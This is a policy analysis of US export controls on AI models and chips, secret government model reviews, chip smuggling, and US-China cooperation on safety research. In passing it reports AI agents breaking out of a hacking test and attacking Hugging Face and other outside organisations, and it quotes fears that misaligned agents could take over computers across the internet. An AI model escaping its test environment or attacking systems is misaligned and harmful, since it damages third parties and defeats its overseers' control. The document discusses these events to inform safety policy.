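Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada, and they could not do their jobs without Fable 5. Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

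Legion also made a free speech argument. The main sanctions law forbids the government to block "informational materials", such as books and films, and Legion says this includes Fable 5. Harvard Law Review considers this arguable. But Lutnick relied on the 2018 Act, which has no such limit. A First Amendment claim would not depend on which law he used. Customers could argue that the government had cut them off from a source of information, and the government could answer that it was controlling a hacking tool, regardless of any opinions in the model's output.

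Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and no court appears to have ruled on it. A judge could dismiss the case because there is no longer an order to set aside. Legion could argue that Lutnick kept the right to impose the same requirement again. If the court never rules on the order, other companies will not know whether BIS can control access to their models until the government tries again or Congress changes the law.

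### Government review of later models

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that created a voluntary review of powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The tests do not cover biology, where the case for holding a model back is stronger.

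Trump specified that the review did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lutnick still imposed a licence requirement by letter, under a different law. A company that declines a voluntary review must now consider that it might receive a similar letter.

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request and described this as a short-term step. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that OpenAI also called such government reviews unsustainable.

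Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, objected to this wider pattern. He wrote that Trump had been right to try to win the AI race through innovation, and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. He worried that American companies would have to wait for officials while Chinese companies kept releasing models. A delay of a few weeks is small compared with a lead of about half a year, but an unpredictable delay makes it harder for customers to plan, which may matter more to them than having the best model.

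Five Democratic U.S. senators (2026) made a similar argument in August. They noted that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List roughly doubled after the June order. They did not name the laboratory, but their description fits Z.ai. If they meant Z.ai, the order may explain only part of the rise, because the company released GLM-5.2 four days after the order. The senators asked for public standards, a way for companies to appeal and a law to replace case-by-case decisions. Anthropic also supports a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process.

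Anthropic has begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging ways round a model's safeguards. The current proposal has four measures:

- How much more the user can do than with existing tools.
- How many kinds of attack the technique works for.
- How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- How easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

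If Anthropic's tests are right, the weakness in Amazon's report would score low on the first measure. A public scale like this would at least have given Anthropic and the government something specific to debate in June.

The government has moved towards secrecy instead. White House officials said they had finished the details of the voluntary review by the 1 August deadline but planned to share them only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

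The rules were still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, lists basic unanswered questions, including which models the review covers and whether participating companies may still share their models with other governments. Any limits on such sharing could affect UK AISI, which often tests American models before release.

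Anthropic still releases its strongest models in two versions. In September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The company had planned this division before the June order, but officials now have a say in who gets the restricted version.

A review before release matters most for open-weight models. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, Lutnick's letter three days later would have come too late, because the weights would already have been outside the EAR and anyone could have copied them. But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the new rules. Those developers may therefore have to decide whether to submit a model for review without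 knowing what the government will test or what result would count against publication.

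## Do chip controls make it safer to release models?

US law lets an American company publish a model's weights for anyone in China to download, but requires a licence to sell a Chinese company the chips best suited to running that model. A Commerce Department rule widened this difference in November 2026. It restricted the renting of American chips abroad and formally deleted the control on model weights that the department had never enforced, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

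A chip shortage could make releasing models safer, because Chinese developers would train fewer frontier models and run fewer copies of any model they downloaded. But the shortage also gives them more reason to want other developers' models, which save them the compute needed to train their own.

### What 10,000 chips can do

Suppose a Chinese company has 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips and wants to train a model with 10²⁶ calculations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took. Each chip can do about 989 trillion calculations a second, and a training run typically achieves about 40 per cent of that. Training would take nearly ten months and occupy all the chips.

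Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, generated about 14,800 tokens a second with a model that used 37 billion parameters at a time. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion, so eight similar chips might generate 5,300 tokens a second, enough for about 100 agents generating 50 tokens a second each. On that basis, 10,000 chips could run about 130,000 agents. The real number would be lower, because Kimi K3 needs a lot of memory and agents have to read text as well as generate it.

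Even a tenth of that number would be far more than a hacking group needs, though too few for an internet company with hundreds of millions of users. A chip shortage therefore limits commercial use much more than espionage, especially if the state can take chips from companies, and it doesn't limit criminals outside China.

The shortage does make foreign weights more valuable. A company that downloads a model instead of training one saves those ten months, but it gains little if a Chinese developer has already published an equally good model. The outputs of closed American models are more useful because those models are better than any that Chinese developers can download.

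### Anthropic's case for strict controls

In July, Amodei based his argument on scaling laws, the fairly predictable relationship between how much compute a developer uses and how capable its model becomes. Chinese factories can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so he concluded that China "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips", as Anthropic put it. He also wants to stop sales of chipmaking equipment, which China could use to make more chips itself.

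Amodei thinks chip controls also reduce misuse indirectly, because they slow down developers outside US jurisdiction. Distillation partly undermines the controls, so he wants to restrict it too.

The argument gives a strong reason to expect Chinese models to stay behind, but it doesn't guarantee it, because the result depends on how each country divides its chips. American companies spread theirs over many competing models and over a billion users. A government that cared mainly about one military model could concentrate its chips there and accept worse service for everyone else.

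### Nvidia's case for selling

Jensen Huang ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He argued that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also write their software for those chips, and so stay dependent on American technology. Sales lost to Huawei would also give that company the money and experience to compete with Nvidia in other countries.

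Huang also played down the military danger, telling CNN in July 2025 that the Chinese military would not rely on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. But the procurement notices Reuters examined that October showed military bodies still looking for Nvidia chips, including ones the United States had banned.

The revenue at stake is large, though Nvidia is doing well without most of it. Huang estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion a year in 2025. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Nvidia's total revenue rose by 103 per cent from a year earlier, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026). That implies revenue of about $116 billion, so the licensed sales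 made up roughly 2 per cent.

Huawei's main problem seems to be making enough chips rather than finding customers, so in the short run a ban on Nvidia's chips does little to help it expand and leaves Chinese companies with less compute in total. Huang's argument that a ban speeds up Chinese substitution is more plausible over five or ten years, because Huawei's extra revenue can pay for research and new factories.

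A more immediate problem with his idea that sales keep China dependent is that Beijing doesn't want to be dependent. It restricted H200 imports after Washington had approved the sales, even though Chinese companies wanted more compute.

Nvidia has become more cautious since Huang left. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". The board set up a committee on national security and export controls. A Beijing analyst told the state-run Global Times that Nvidia could lose its competitive edge by restricting itself.

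### Where the other companies stand

OpenAI's written position on export controls has been closer to Anthropic's than Altman's doubts about the controls suggest. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that the government keep American AI systems and chips out of China while making them easier for friendly countries to buy.

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to China. Amazon's cloud division privately told Senate staff that it supported the bill too. Both companies buy large numbers of chips, so the bill would have given them priority over Chinese buyers. Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill.

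However, Microsoft has objected to limits on chip exports to countries other than China. Its president, Brad Smith, argued in early 2025 that the Diffusion Rule would push countries such as India and Switzerland towards Chinese suppliers. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, has much the same interest in selling to China.

Meta supports both open weights and chip controls. The two policies are compatible because open weights spread American models widely, while chip controls limit access to the hardware needed to train better ones.

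### Which chips China may buy

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of calculations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. The H100 and H200 both score about 15,800 (989 × 16), and the newer B200 scores 36,000.

The United States first restricted such chips in October 2022 and later tightened the limits. In January 2026 it began considering licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, which include the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not the B200. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, an exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, and check who will use them. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and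 several other countries. The government also collects a 25 per cent duty, because the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Several large internet companies each received about 10,000. Beijing then withheld approval for large imports, and by November about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting cited by AsiaOne. If each chip sold for $30,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales would account for only 80,000, so either Nvidia sold most of the rest in other quarters or the 600,000 estimate is too high.

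If it is right, those chips matter a great deal. Working together, 600,000 H200s could in theory do 10²⁶ calculations in about five days. Such a cluster would be hard to build, but if the Chinese government changed its mind, it could quickly relieve much of its companies' shortage.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She did not say why, or whether it would start again. The licensing policy has not changed.

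### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could lawfully use chips abroad that it was not allowed to import into China. A company in Malaysia, for example, would buy Nvidia's chips and put them in a local data centre. The developer's engineers would log in from Beijing, train a model and download the finished weights.

BIS used to hold that remote use of software or rented computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in the development of Kimi K3, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

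For a year, Chinese companies may also have been able to buy the chips through their foreign subsidiaries. After Commerce stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it was unclear whether such sales needed a licence. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that they did, wherever the subsidiary was (BIS, 2026). Data centres could keep using the chips they already had. Nobody has established how many chips were shipped in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

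BIS announced the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP, which is about 750 H100s or 330 B200s, and it applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and work as one. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is based in China.

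BIS controls the supply of the chips and avoided declaring that remote use is itself an export, which was the disputed step in the June order against Anthropic. A data centre that later switches its chips to a Chinese customer can also need a licence.

A developer with 750 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, in about five months. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take nearly 11 years on the same chips. The limit therefore allows a developer to run experiments and use models, but not to train a new frontier model. A developer might try to rent smaller clusters in several unconnected data centres, but these would be much less useful for one large training run.

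| What a Chinese company wants | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's B200 or newer chips | Banned |
| H200 or MI325X | Licence, decided case by case; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Advanced chips for a subsidiary abroad | Licence |
| Rented compute abroad above 12 million TPP | The chip supplier needs a licence |
| Rented compute abroad below that limit | No licence under the remote-access rule |

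Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This exemption could become a serious gap, because a company can use the same chips to recommend videos one month and train a language model the next.

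Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to American companies' own data centres there are exempt if the exporter files reports. Microsoft, Amazon and Google can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than local competitors.

Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026). A week earlier Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised Commerce for acting too slowly, and Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A future truce between the two governments could weaken enforcement if officials wanted to avoid a similar conflict.

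### Smuggling and Chinese-made chips

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times found that Chinese dealers sold at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips in three months of 2025.

The largest suspected case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides compute to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Its former head, Alice Huang, reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). According to a headline in The Information, Jensen Huang's ties to her enabled more than $7 billion in chip sales to China. He resigned after scrutiny of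 that relationship.

Neither figure is an estimate of smuggling. Renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers could have been legal before November, but secretly moving them to China was illegal. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Singapore has also investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia.

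China's own production of AI chips is growing from a low level. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. By its specifications, each 910C is about four-fifths as fast as Nvidia's H200. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated that Huawei's output would provide 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026. On his estimate, Huawei would fall further behind despite making many more chips, because Nvidia's output would grow faster.

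These numbers support Amodei's claim that China is short of compute, but they also show that smuggling is only one way around the controls. The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong outnumber CNAS's central estimate of the chips smuggled in a year by four to one. Decisions about legal sales and rentals may therefore affect China's supply more than catching smugglers does.

### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

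The most direct evidence that the measures are working is Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's forecast of slower releases. The new rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects twelve months or more between major releases, instead of six, if it loses all its overseas compute. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027, Constantin reported.

All of this comes from unnamed people familiar with the companies. A developer running late has reason to blame US chip controls, and one seeking investors has reason to play down its problems. Z.ai's missed target can at least be observed, while Moonshot's twelve-month figure is a worst-case forecast.

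Chip limits and safeguards against distillation also became stricter in the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate. The safeguards reportedly caused part of Z.ai's delay. The remote-access rule cannot explain why Z.ai was behind schedule by November, because the rule had only just taken effect and existing services had another 90 days. So far, the evidence that the new rule has an effect is mostly predictions.

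Data centre operators in Asia have already been approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, the Business Times reports. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November. Both are consistent with a loss of Chinese customers, though rental prices also change for other reasons.

The two developers are exposed to different degrees. Z.ai has opened part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. Moonshot trains its models on rented chips abroad and has been looking for more capacity in Europe, as Constantin reported. The rule also applies to data centres in Europe, so Moonshot would have to stay below the limit or its supplier would need a licence. Moonshot also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. If Kimi K4 slips much further than GLM-5.5, that will be some evidence that access to chips matters more than access to American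 models' answers.

### How a longer lag changes what is safe to publish

Suppose each new Moonshot model is six months behind the frontier at release. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its best model is nine months behind on average, because the lag grows from six months to twelve before the next release. If it releases one a year, the average lag is twelve months. Doubling the interval therefore adds three months to the average lag, even if each new model is as close to the frontier as before.

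By slowing Chinese AI development, chip controls give American companies more time to find and fix software flaws before attackers can download a model that exploits them. They do not make it safer to publish an American frontier model, because its weights are more valuable to China when Chinese models are further behind. If Chinese models are a year behind instead of nine months, the weights of the best American model would give Chinese developers a year of progress, and they already have enough chips to run it.

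Chip controls have less effect on the risk of publishing a model that only matches the best open Chinese one, but they do help such a model compete. If Kimi K4 isn't released until the middle of 2027, Meta and other American developers will have several extra months to win over the people likely to use Kimi K4.

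## Can American and Chinese researchers share safety findings without sharing capability?

American companies can share some safety findings with China at little risk, especially reports of accidents and methods for checking whether a developer is keeping an agreement. Unlike weights or chips, these findings could help Chinese developers prevent harm that would reach the United States. A Chinese model that escaped its developer's control could attack American computers as easily as Chinese ones, and criminals anywhere can download a Chinese model with weak safeguards. China's government has just as much to fear from an accident at an American laboratory.

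But some safety research also makes models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer. Developers used it to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but it also taught them to follow instructions, which made products such as ChatGPT much more useful. Other safety research exposes weaknesses. To work out whether AI could shut down an American power grid, for example, researchers need to know how the grid's operators defend it.

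### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four ways in which joint safety research could backfire:

- It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It could help the rival more than the country in the lead.
- It could reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as the defences of a power grid.
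- It could give a dishonest partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues then looked at four areas of research. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification (ways to check claims about AI systems) and shared protocols than on infrastructure or evaluations, though they did not advise against the last two. They based this ranking on reasoning rather than measurement. They also left the benefits of cooperation for later work, so the ranking compares only the risks.

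*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by scientists from several countries, builds on their paper. The agenda recommends that even competitors share certain safety information. The promising areas it lists include some risk evaluations, as well as verification and standards for managing risk.

### Which safety information is riskiest to share?

Applying the four risks to the main kinds of safety information gives roughly this order, from least to most risky.

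| Kind of information | Usually safe to share | Better kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | What the model did and how people noticed | Software flaws that nobody has fixed yet |
| Ways to verify an agreement | Methods for checking a specific claim | The layout and security of a data centre |
| Security practice | General standards for protecting weights | A company's own defences |
| Evaluation methods | Testing software and ways to make scores reliable | Tricks that get better performance out of a model |
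| Alignment training methods | Methods that only restrain a model | Methods that also make it more useful |
| Test results for dangerous skills | The overall result | Test questions, working attacks and laboratory procedures |

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, so it reveals little about how to build a model. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a Chinese developer could watch for the same behaviour in its own agents without learning how OpenAI had trained the models. But incident reports do give rivals some idea of how capable an unreleased model is. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries first agree on what counts as an incident and who should report it to whom.

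Verification methods carry little risk of spreading capability, because knowing how much compute a developer used does not make anyone's training more efficient. Inspections are riskier, since someone who counts the chips in a data centre may also see how the company guards it. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem by letting countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A partner could also hide a flaw in a verification tool so that it could cheat undetected. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying large rewards for finding flaws.

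Countries already cooperate on encryption standards while keeping their own systems secret, and they could cooperate on standards for protecting model weights in the same way. Such a standard can require a company to limit who may copy its weights without requiring it to disclose how it does so. The benefit would be modest, however, because most Chinese laboratories publish their weights.

Evaluation methods are riskier to share because testers have to get the best performance out of a model to find out how dangerous it could be. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. A rival could use the next such trick immediately. A good test of a dangerous skill also helps anyone trying to develop that skill measure their progress. General testing software doesn't have these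 problems, and UK AISI already publishes its own, Inspect.

Alignment training can improve a product directly, as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did. A method that stops an AI agent from deleting the wrong files makes the agent both safer and easier to sell. Other methods mainly remove abilities. GRAM, which AE Studio and Anthropic tested, lets a developer remove a model's knowledge of virology, so a Chinese laboratory that adopted it would gain little capability.

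Detailed results of tests for dangerous skills are the riskiest to share. The finding that a model can help a novice make a known virus is a useful warning to other governments, but a transcript showing exactly how it helped would also help novices make the virus. Tests of chemical, biological and nuclear skills can also draw on secret government knowledge.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants both countries to publish their latest research on alignment and on keeping models under control. Its 2026 paper, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, argues that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers could use the findings to make their models safer, including the open-weight ones that Americans download. This argument is convincing for methods that only restrain a model. The think tank also says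 that better alignment gives no company or country a lasting competitive advantage, which is harder to accept given the commercial success of RLHF.

### Sharing nuclear locks with the Soviet Union

The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, say this was possible because both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war and because the early devices were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

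Researchers can share incident reports and rules about who may approve a risky experiment without making anyone's model more capable, much as engineers can describe a bomb's lock without explaining how to build the bomb. Alignment training is much harder to separate from capability, because it changes the same weights that give a model its abilities.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a better comparison for an agreement to limit AI development. American and Soviet scientists measured each other's underground nuclear tests, which helped the two governments make progress on arms control. An underground explosion shakes the ground, so it can be detected from far away. But a training run produces no comparable signal, so checking a limit on AI would probably require much more access.

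### What American companies do

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their models in China and say the United States must protect its lead, but they also call for cooperation with China on safety, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). These positions are compatible if the companies share only findings that do little to make models more capable, though neither has published a list of what it would share.

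US AI companies have talked to Chinese experts since at least 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva that July and October, according to a Financial Times report relayed by DailyAI. Google DeepMind was briefed but did not attend. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were reportedly absent too, so the talks did not include some of the companies that would have to apply any safety advice.

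In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. It briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to safety, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said the American researchers mainly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

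The information in that briefing went mostly from China to the United States, and nothing in Maxwell's account suggests that OpenAI shared unpublished findings. Google DeepMind has also joined discussions that Concordia hosted. Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment, but that does not mean it refuses such contacts, and it attended the Geneva meetings.

Companies can share many findings by publishing them, because Chinese researchers read the safety reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release. Publishing is also easier under US export law, since sending a safety method privately to a company such as Z.ai might need a licence. Private contacts are most useful for urgent warnings and for details that would help attackers if published.

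### Proposals to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, four days after the open letter on weights, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at first (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by September. The signatories warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them.

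*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". It does not say what those tools should be or ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, who agree on this request even though their companies disagree about open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement as companies.

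Amodei made a more specific proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He gives two reasons for slowing down. AI's growing ability to build its own successors has sped up progress since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

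He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
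3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The third step requires China's cooperation, as does the worldwide testing that Amodei called for in July. He wrote in the September essay that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but also that the United States should keep its chip restrictions and slow China's progress. These aims do not strictly contradict each other, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits while competing in almost everything else, but they give Chinese officials an obvious reason to distrust an offer of cooperation.

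At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Amodei suggested starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would next build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Mark Zuckerberg did not join them, although Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the July statement. Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out principles for legislation and lists Anthropic's voluntary steps towards them.

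### How China has responded

China has researchers who could use shared findings. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the origins of China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes to a small group of scientists who became worried about AI safety in the late 2010s. Officials then began to pay attention to safety, though they still gave priority to economic growth. The Shanghai AI Laboratory already tests models with some of the methods that American and British evaluators use. But as of November 2025, Chinese companies had not systematically adopted tests for dangerous abilities, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Many of them might therefore benefit more from learning how to run basic tests than from seeing the latest American research.

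The Chinese government rejected Amodei's essay but not the idea of cooperation. Asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned on 14 September against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The next day Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the need for cooperation on AI was growing, ABC News reported.

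Shortly before the official talks, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, set out two principles that many observers read as Beijing's conditions. The first was that the two countries should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The second was that the United States should show that any rules apply equally to its own companies, including through outside audits. The Center for American Progress considers the second condition mostly met, because Washington has already restricted American models and Illinois will require independent audits. But Beijing can reasonably disagree, because those audits don't begin until 2028 and the White House keeps its own review rules secret.

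In July, China also launched its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. At the launch, President Xi Jinping called for AI to be open and to stay under human control. Those aims could conflict, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous.

### The official talks

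Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. The two governments had held one round of such talks under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in the week of 21 September. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue between the two countries, although they had held an earlier one in Geneva. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Reuters reported that, before the meeting, American officials had also suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks.

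On 24 September the notification system was still only a proposal. That morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China felt the same. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always stay under human control. Roytburg points out that this let Beijing present itself as the more responsible government, even though Washington had made the only concrete proposal.

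The evidence on risk supports a notification system, because incident reports are among the safest things to share. Getting officials to use it may be harder. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The system would also need clear rules about which incidents to report and how quickly, or each government could decide that its own accidents did not qualify.

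### Commercial motives

Chinese commentators suspect that American companies want a slowdown to protect their lead. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) notes that Amodei's essay appeared while Anthropic was buying huge amounts of compute, a day after its plans to sell shares became public. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, told the state-run newspaper that leading companies could afford stricter testing more easily than later entrants.

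Americans have made the same objection. David Sacks called the proposal regulatory capture. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

Anthropic has not visibly slowed down. Two months after the essay, it released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record on Epoch AI's index. This broke no promise, because the only one of his three steps that Anthropic took by itself was to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI paused the training of new models in July after their models had hacked outside organisations, but largely resumed once they strengthened their safeguards. These pauses are better evidence of real concern than an essay, although both companies also had reputations to protect.

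The July statement is harder to explain as one company's strategy, since employees of several rivals signed it, though many of them probably own shares in their employers and so have a financial interest too. But motive matters little for most safety findings, because a Chinese laboratory can test whether a safety method works without trusting the company that published it. It matters much more when Americans ask China to slow down, because Chinese developers would give up progress immediately and might never see the benefit.

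### One-sided compliance

On 8 September, Bessent gave the main American objection to a slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, American companies could lose their lead of roughly half a year.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American development would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. It recommends starting with domestic rules before trying to extend them abroad. The argument about China is partly right, since distillation probably saves the leading Chinese laboratories several months. But they also make progress independently, so a long American slowdown would still shrink the US lead.

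An agreement to slow AI development could also restrict the United States more than China, because the country in the lead has more to give up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war, and the two governments agree to monitor mainly American development, because China has too little compute to need much monitoring. In return, China might get access to the previous generation of American models.

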